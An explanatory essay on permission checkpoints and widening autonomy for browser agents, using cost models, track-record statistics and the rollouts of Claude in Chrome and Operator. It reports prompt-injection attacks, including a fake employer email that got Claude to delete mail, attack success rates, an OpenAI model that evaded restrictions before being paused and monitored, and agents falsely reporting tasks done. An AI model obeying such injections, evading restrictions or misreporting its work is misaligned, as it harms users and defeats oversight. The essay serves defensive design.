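Suppose a purchasing manager asks a browser agent to collect the price of one product from 60 suppliers' websites, enter the prices in a spreadsheet and email it to a colleague. The agent spends just under two minutes on each supplier and is ready to send the email after 117 minutes.

The manager could check every ten minutes. If each of the 12 checks takes a minute, they cost $6 at $30 an hour.

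Checkpoints could instead depend on what happens in the task:

- After the first three suppliers, the manager spends two minutes checking the columns, the currency and whether the prices include tax.
- If a site requires a login, or a price is more than double or less than half the median so far, the agent asks about it. Suppose this happens twice and takes a minute each time.
- Before the email goes out, the manager spends two minutes checking the recipient, the attachment and a list of prices the agent couldn't find.

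These four checks cost $3. If the agent has misunderstood which price to record, the manager finds out after about six minutes, with three rows to redo. On the timed schedule, the manager finds out after ten minutes, with five rows to redo, so there is little difference.

The timing of the check matters much more for the email. At the last ten-minute check before the email is sent, the agent hasn't yet chosen a recipient, and by the next check the email has gone. Suppose again that there is a 2% chance of a wrong recipient, that the mistake would cost $1,000, and that the manager would catch it 80% of the time if asked. The expected loss is $20 with the timed schedule and $4 with a checkpoint before sending. Including the manager's time, the timed schedule costs $26 and the event-based one $7.

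Timed checks are better than event-based checkpoints at catching problems that nobody anticipated. Suppose that from supplier 25 onwards, the agent records members-only discount prices. These are only slightly too low, so they don't trigger a question. With event-based checkpoints, the manager may not notice until the end, when 36 rows are wrong. A timed check could reveal the problem after a few rows.

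One extra check halfway through would reduce this risk. The software could show five rows beside the pages they came from, which might take the manager two minutes and cost $1. Six of the first 30 rows are wrong, so five rows chosen at random would include at least one wrong row about 70% of the time. The five most recent rows would all be wrong, but checking only recent rows would miss an error confined to the beginning. A mixture of recent and random rows is probably best.

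The schedules also differ if the manager is in a meeting from minute 15 to minute 75. If the agent has to wait at every timed check, it stops at minute 20 and loses 55 minutes. If it doesn't have to wait, the manager misses six checks. With event-based checkpoints, the agent can set aside a supplier that requires a login and continue with the others, and only the email has to wait for the manager. The software should enforce that wait, because two hours of web pages could trigger compaction and remove the instruction to wait from the agent's memory.

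## Starting with narrow permissions and widening them

After approving the same price-list email every month for a year, the purchasing manager may want to let the agent send it alone. But twelve correct emails are weak evidence that the agent is reliable. An agent that picked the wrong recipient 10% of the time would still have about a 28% chance of getting all twelve right. With every new agent, designers likewise have to decide how much freedom to give it at first and what would justify giving it more.

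### Why start cautious

At first, nobody knows how often an agent fails at a particular kind of task. Suppose a new agent is equally likely to get 1% or 10% of its actions wrong, for an average of 5.5%. Suppose also that an error costs $40, a permission prompt costs 50 cents, and the user catches 80% of errors when prompted. A prompt then saves an average of 0.8 × 0.055 × $40, or $1.76, which is more than its 50-cent cost, so the agent should ask.

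Asking permission also helps show whether the agent is good or bad. The user would get through 50 prompts without noticing an error about 67% of the time with a good agent, but only about 1.5% of the time with a bad one. If the user notices no errors in 50 prompts, the chance that the agent is bad falls from 50% to about 2%, and its expected error rate falls to 1.2%. Another prompt would then save only 39 cents, so the agent can stop asking.

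Without the prompts, the designer would learn the same thing from errors that nobody stopped. That may be tolerable if each error costs $40. But if the agent deletes the only copy of a file, the user can't recover it, whereas a designer who has withheld a permission for too long can grant it the next day.

### What too much caution costs

This argument depends on the user catching errors. A user who caught only 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's testers did, would save 30 cents per prompt, so the prompts wouldn't be worth showing even for an untried agent. Too many prompts can also make the agent less safe, because users start clicking through them or switch the checks off.

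Delay also deprives users of time they could have saved. If an agent would save each user 20 minutes a week, each loses nearly nine hours when it is held back for six months, worth about $260 at $30 an hour. The delay is worthwhile only if it prevents more than that much harm per user.

Waiting a long time to widen permissions also delays the evidence needed to justify widening them. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* argues that internal tests can't reproduce the full variety of people's browsing, and OpenAI similarly says that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour. A record built up under close supervision may also overstate how well the agent does alone, because it reflects the combined performance of the agent and its user.

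These objections apply mainly to frequent prompts. A designer can also start cautiously by limiting the sites, accounts or number of users, which requires much less attention from anyone. Willison doubted that even this would be enough. When Anthropic announced its browser pilot, he called the approach the most open-eyed he had seen, but wrote that it "still feels doomed to failure". He didn't think it reasonable to expect ordinary users to make good decisions about the security risks.

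### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose an agent completes n comparable runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If an agent completes 300 runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. An agent that failed more often than that would have less than a 5% chance of completing all 300 without a failure. The agent could still fail, and one failure in the 300 runs would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

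Whether a 1% failure rate is good enough depends on the action. If correcting a badly filled-in form takes $2 worth of the user's time, that rate costs two cents per form on average. If a failure means losing a $5,000 payment to the wrong account, it costs $50 per payment on average.

Putting the bound into the rule for a single prompt gives the number of clean runs needed before the prompt stops being worthwhile, which is roughly 3 × q × L ÷ c. With an 80% catch rate and a 50-cent prompt, the results are:

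| Action | Cost of an error | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in a form that the user can correct | $2 | 10 |
| Order something the user can return | $25 | 120 |
| Send an email to a possibly wrong recipient | $1,000 | 4,800 |
| Make a payment that nobody can recover | $5,000 | 24,000 |

A company that pays 20 bills a month would need 100 years to collect 24,000 error-free payments. A developer with many customers could collect them much sooner, but their combined record may be weak evidence of how an agent would handle one customer's unusual vendor.

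If the user catches only 20% of errors, the number of payments falls to 6,000. The number falls because the prompt is less useful, not because the agent is safer, so the designer should look for a better safeguard, such as a spending cap.

The runs also have to be comparable, and someone has to check them. An agent's record on 300 invoices from one vendor's site is little evidence of how it will do on another's. If reviewers notice only half of all failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 2% after 300 runs with no noticed failures. The agent's own reports can't replace checking, because Peng and colleagues found that agents often report a task as finished when the result is wrong.

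### Updating the estimate run by run

A designer can't always wait for 300 runs, and real records include some failures. A *beta distribution* gives a running estimate of the success rate θ that works with fewer runs and counts failures. It describes uncertainty about θ with two numbers, a and b. Its density is proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1 − θ)^(b−1), and its mean is a ÷ (a + b). After s successes and f failures, a increases by s and b increases by f.

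If a and b both start at 1, every success rate is equally likely at the start. Ten clean runs raise a to 11, which gives an estimated success rate of 11 ÷ 12, or about 92%. After 300 clean runs, the estimate is 301 ÷ 302, or 99.67%, and the probability that the failure rate is below 1% is 95%. If the next run fails, b rises to 2 and the estimated failure rate doubles from 0.33% to 0.66%.

The starting values also affect the estimate. A designer who expects a new agent to fail one time in ten could set a to 18 and b to 2, as if 20 earlier runs had included two failures. After 300 clean runs, the designer's estimate of the failure rate would be about 0.6%.

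The agent can act without asking more often if the designer uses the average estimate of its failure rate instead of the upper bound. At the average of 0.33%, a prompt stops being worthwhile for errors that cost less than about $189. At the upper bound of 1%, that threshold falls to about $62. Using the average minimises expected cost if the starting values are sensible. Using the upper bound leaves a margin in case the designer has been too optimistic, which is worth having when a mistake would be permanent.

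### When a record stops counting

A track record covers one model working on certain sites. If the developer replaces the model or a vendor redesigns its billing page, some of the old evidence no longer applies. One way to allow for this is to keep only a fraction of the earlier counts. Keeping a tenth turns 300 clean runs into 30, which raises the estimated failure rate from 0.33% to about 3% and the upper bound from 1% to about 9%. Choosing the fraction takes judgement, but keeping the whole record means assuming that nothing important has changed.

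Changes in attackers' incentives are harder to allow for. Criminals have little reason to study an agent that only fills in forms. Once the agent can make payments, its earlier clean record is weak evidence of how it will cope with deliberate attacks.

Attackers can also try repeatedly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports tests by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If a payment agent reads incoming invoices, an attacker can easily try again by sending another one.

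Newer models resist prompt injection better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks in a general Gray Swan test succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts against Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In a separate set of 129 browser scenarios, no attacks succeeded against Opus 5. Counting each scenario once, that result is still compatible with a true success rate of about 2.3%, and it covers only the kinds of attack the testers had thought of.

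### Claude in Chrome from pilot to general availability

Anthropic took about a year to release Claude in Chrome fully and published attack rates during the rollout. The dates up to December 2025 come from its *Claude in Chrome Release Notes*, and the last row comes from its *Claude in Chrome is generally available*.

| Date | Who had access | Change in what Claude could do | Successful attacks with safeguards |
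|---|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | First release | 11.2% |
| 16 September 2025 | 10,000 Max subscribers | Longer tasks that continue when the user switches tabs | No figure in the release notes |
| 29 September 2025 | Everyone on the Max waitlist | Work across several tabs | No figure in the release notes |
| 24 November 2025 | All Max subscribers | Plan approval and scheduled tasks | 1.4% with Opus 4.5 |
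| 18 December 2025 | All paid plans | Recorded workflows; site lists set by administrators | No figure in the release notes |
| August 2026 | General availability on all paid plans | Automatic approval of actions | 0% with Opus 5 and Sonnet 5; 0.3% with Fable 5 |

The attack rates come from three different tests, so they don't form a single trend.

For the pilot, Anthropic ran 123 test cases based on 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one attack that succeeded before the safeguards were added, an email that claimed to come from the user's employer said messages had to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene", and Claude deleted the user's mail without asking. The new safeguards stopped it. They also cut the success rate from 35.7% to zero on a small set of attacks designed for browsers, such as instructions hidden in form fields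 or tab titles.

The pilot's restrictions reflected these results. Anthropic blocked Claude from financial, adult and piracy sites, and Claude was supposed to ask before publishing, buying or sharing personal data. Anthropic looked for trusted testers whose work wasn't safety-critical, but it already offered them an experimental autonomous mode with some safeguards for highly sensitive actions. The pilot therefore limited the number of people at risk more than the autonomy each of them could give Claude.

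Anthropic also said it wanted attack rates much closer to zero before releasing the extension more widely. Three weeks later, it increased the number of users tenfold. The safeguards may have improved by then, but the release notes for the two September expansions contain no evidence of this.

By November, Anthropic had a harder test, in which an automated attacker could combine known techniques and make 100 attempts in each environment. With the original safeguards, 7.6% of attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded, and improved safeguards cut this to 1.4%. The rate for Haiku 4.5, which had become the extension's default model in October, was 2.4%. These are rates per attempt, so an attacker who keeps trying could have a much higher chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic acknowledged that even 1% was a meaningful risk.

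The August 2026 test shows how quickly such a figure can go out of date. Anthropic ran stronger attacks, supplied by professional red-teamers (people paid to find weaknesses), against Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards it had in November 2025. Attacks succeeded 16.7% of the time, compared with 1.4% on the earlier test. The rate without safeguards was 17.6%, so safeguards that had worked well in November made almost no difference. The comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic had also changed the model's reasoning settings and the grading. Even so, a user relying on the 1.4% figure would have greatly underestimated the danger from a skilled attacker.

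Opus 5 did better against the same attacks, which succeeded 3.8% of the time without extra safeguards and 0% of the time with Anthropic's current scanners and the safety check on each action. Anthropic manually reviewed the few successful attacks against Fable 5 and found that all were in low-severity scenarios. This is reasonable evidence for letting Claude do more routine work without asking, though it comes from Anthropic, which sells Claude, and covers only attacks, not Claude's own mistakes.

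### Which restrictions Anthropic loosened

At first, users could approve single actions or whole sites. From November 2025 they could approve whole plans, and from August 2026 they could leave most approvals to an automated check. Anthropic also loosened some fixed restrictions. It blocked financial sites in the pilot, but Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* now says that Claude asks for permission before opening them. Anthropic still lists these sites among the default blocked categories on its troubleshooting page, so users can't be sure which rule applies.

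Between August and November 2026, Anthropic changed its rule on permanent deletion. It used to prohibit this in every permission mode, but its current permissions guide allows it with the user's explicit permission. In the pilot, a fake security email persuaded Claude to delete mail, so users now have to rely on the permission prompt to stop an attack that the ban would have ruled out. The prompt should at least show how many messages Claude is about to delete and where the request came from.

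The rule on purchases became stricter instead. Claude asked before buying things in the pilot, but the current guide prohibits purchases altogether. However, when Anthropic introduced the new side panel, it said that Claude still asks before making a purchase. If the ban is the actual rule, Anthropic has decided against letting Claude spend money despite a year of lower attack rates.

Anthropic's advice to users also remains cautious. *Get started with Claude in Chrome* still calls the extension "risky", and the safety page recommends a separate browser profile without access to sensitive accounts, even though it reports an attack rate below 0.08% with Opus 4.8 on an internal test that combines known techniques. Anthropic evidently doesn't think this rate makes the extension safe for managing a bank account.

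### Operator's path into ChatGPT

OpenAI released Operator more quickly but from a safer starting point. Its remote browser began without the user's logins, while Claude in Chrome could use every session already open in the user's browser. OpenAI limited the January 2025 preview to Pro subscribers in the United States. It planned to extend access to Plus, Team and Enterprise users, and to build Operator into ChatGPT once it was confident in the agent's safety and usability at scale.

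In May, OpenAI replaced Operator's GPT-4o model with one based on o3, though the version for outside developers stayed on GPT-4o. OpenAI kept the same layers of safeguards and gave the new model extra training on when to ask for confirmation and when to refuse. It had to retest the confirmations because the results for GPT-4o couldn't show how the new model would behave.

The preview ended in July 2025, less than six months after it began, when OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT agent. OpenAI then became stricter again with ChatGPT's cloud browser, which at first didn't allow logins or payments. Operator's users had been able to complete both by taking over the browser. A new product doesn't have to inherit its predecessor's permissions, and starting again gave OpenAI a chance to test each one separately.

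### Taking access away and giving it back

Widening permissions safely requires being able to withdraw them. In 2026, OpenAI paused access to an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. A small group of employees had been using the model under monitoring when it began to get around restrictions in ways that OpenAI's evaluations hadn't caught.

OpenAI then turned the incidents into new tests, retrained the model and added a monitor that follows the whole run. It replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. It restored limited internal access under continued monitoring. The safeguards were deliberately conservative at first, and OpenAI has since tuned them to interrupt less.

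Replaying past failures is a good minimum test before restoring access, but it can't reveal new ones. The model also doesn't always act the same way in a replay, so a clean result may be luck. OpenAI reported in July that it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access, but that is a short period of limited use for a model whose failures were rare enough that the original tests missed them.

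OpenAI had to restrict more of its work the following month because of cybersecurity risks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company later restored a narrower way to run code and assessed each workload before letting it resume. OpenAI also reduced standing privileges, and many workloads stayed paused until it could move them to safer environments.

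A browser agent's developer could restore access in the same way. If the agent had emailed an invoice summary to a stranger, the developer could stop it from sending email but still let it download files, then rerun the task on saved pages with a test mailbox. Even if the agent passed, it should at first send email only with approval.

### A stepwise policy

The following policy combines lessons from these cases with the cost rule. It isn't any company's policy, and the numbers of runs are rough.

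| Type of action | At the start | Evidence for promotion | After promotion | Trigger for demotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read and search | Free on a short list of sites | Tests that the site limit holds | Free on more sites | The agent gets past the limit |
| Fill in forms and drafts without submitting them | Free, but the user reviews the result | 10 or more checked drafts without a failure | The user reviews a sample | Two failures in 20 checked runs |
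| Submit something reversible | Ask each time | About 300 checked runs across several sites without a failure | Automatic, with sample checks | Two failures in 20 checked runs, a new model or a redesigned site |
| Send messages | Ask, showing the recipient and attachments | Thousands of checked messages, or software that fixes the recipient | Automatic to approved recipients only | One message to the wrong person, or a successful injection test |
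| Pay, delete permanently or change access rights | Ask each time or prohibit | A clean record, plus enforced limits on amount, payee or scope, plus attack tests | Automatic only within those limits | Any serious error, a changed payee or a new kind of attack |

This order roughly matches what people say they want. Salerno and colleagues surveyed software practitioners and found that 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, while 69.2% were less willing to let an agent delete files. Asked what they would never allow, 61.7% ruled out access to sensitive data. The survey was about coding agents, but the reasons apply equally to browser agents.

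For the riskiest actions, enforced limits are more useful than a longer track record. At one email a month, the invoice agent would need 400 years to send 4,800 emails without an error. If software lets it write only to the accounts department, it cannot email the wrong recipient, and the remaining risk is a wrong total. The designer can then give the agent permission to send the email sooner, especially if the accounts department checks the total before paying.

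The number of failures that triggers a reduction in an agent's permissions should depend on how serious the error is. One wrong payment is enough, but restricting an agent after one misfilled form would often restrict an acceptable one, since an agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 runs. Two failures in 20 runs are a better warning sign for minor errors, because the same agent would have only about a 1.7% chance of failing that often. A developer who checks every group of 20 runs will get more false alarms than that, but they will only lead to a few extra permission prompts.

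Some demotions can be automatic. Claude in Chrome already goes back to asking about each step if its safety check keeps blocking it. Software can detect a change of model or payee just as easily, so either could also trigger a demotion. The demotion should apply only to the type of action affected, because restoring every prompt at once would bring back the fatigue that the promotion had relieved.

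### Whether repeated approvals show trust

The policy counts checked results, not how often the user has clicked "Allow". Salerno and colleagues object to software treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue or time pressure. One of their interviewees worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after a series of similar requests. Counting approvals would be easier, and some researchers have built systems that learn from them. Salerno and colleagues describe one, Hedwig, which uses developers' decisions and feedback to adjust when a coding agent asks for input.

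The objection is strong when a designer uses approvals to estimate reliability. Suppose 2% of an agent's proposed actions are wrong. A careful user who catches 80% of errors would approve 300 actions in a row less than 1% of the time, so an unbroken record from that user would suggest that the agent's error rate is below 2%. A user who catches only 13.6% of errors would approve 300 in a row about 44% of the time, and the software would record the same 300 approvals.

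When an agent works reliably, users' approvals can become weaker evidence for widening its permissions. In the survey, 31.8% of respondents said they supervised an agent less closely once it had proved reliable. That may be a sensible use of their time, but their later approvals then depend partly on their earlier ones, and they may keep approving out of habit even if the model changes.

Approvals can still show what the user wants. Someone who always allows invoice downloads from three vendors probably wants the agent to download those invoices. Rejections are usually more informative, because a tired user who clicks "Allow" by default has no reason to click "Deny". But the user might be rejecting one file rather than downloads in general.

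To tell whether a user approves requests out of preference or fatigue, a designer can have the agent ask about the rule itself. After 40 approved downloads, for example, the agent could ask once whether to download invoices from those three sites without asking again, and show the user how to reverse the decision. The user might click through that prompt too, so the agent should offer it only for actions where the checked results already justify the change. It shouldn't make this offer for payments, however many the user has approved. In the survey, 22.4% of respondents said they refuse blanket permission and prefer to answer each time, so the agent also needs to accept "no" without repeating the offer every week.
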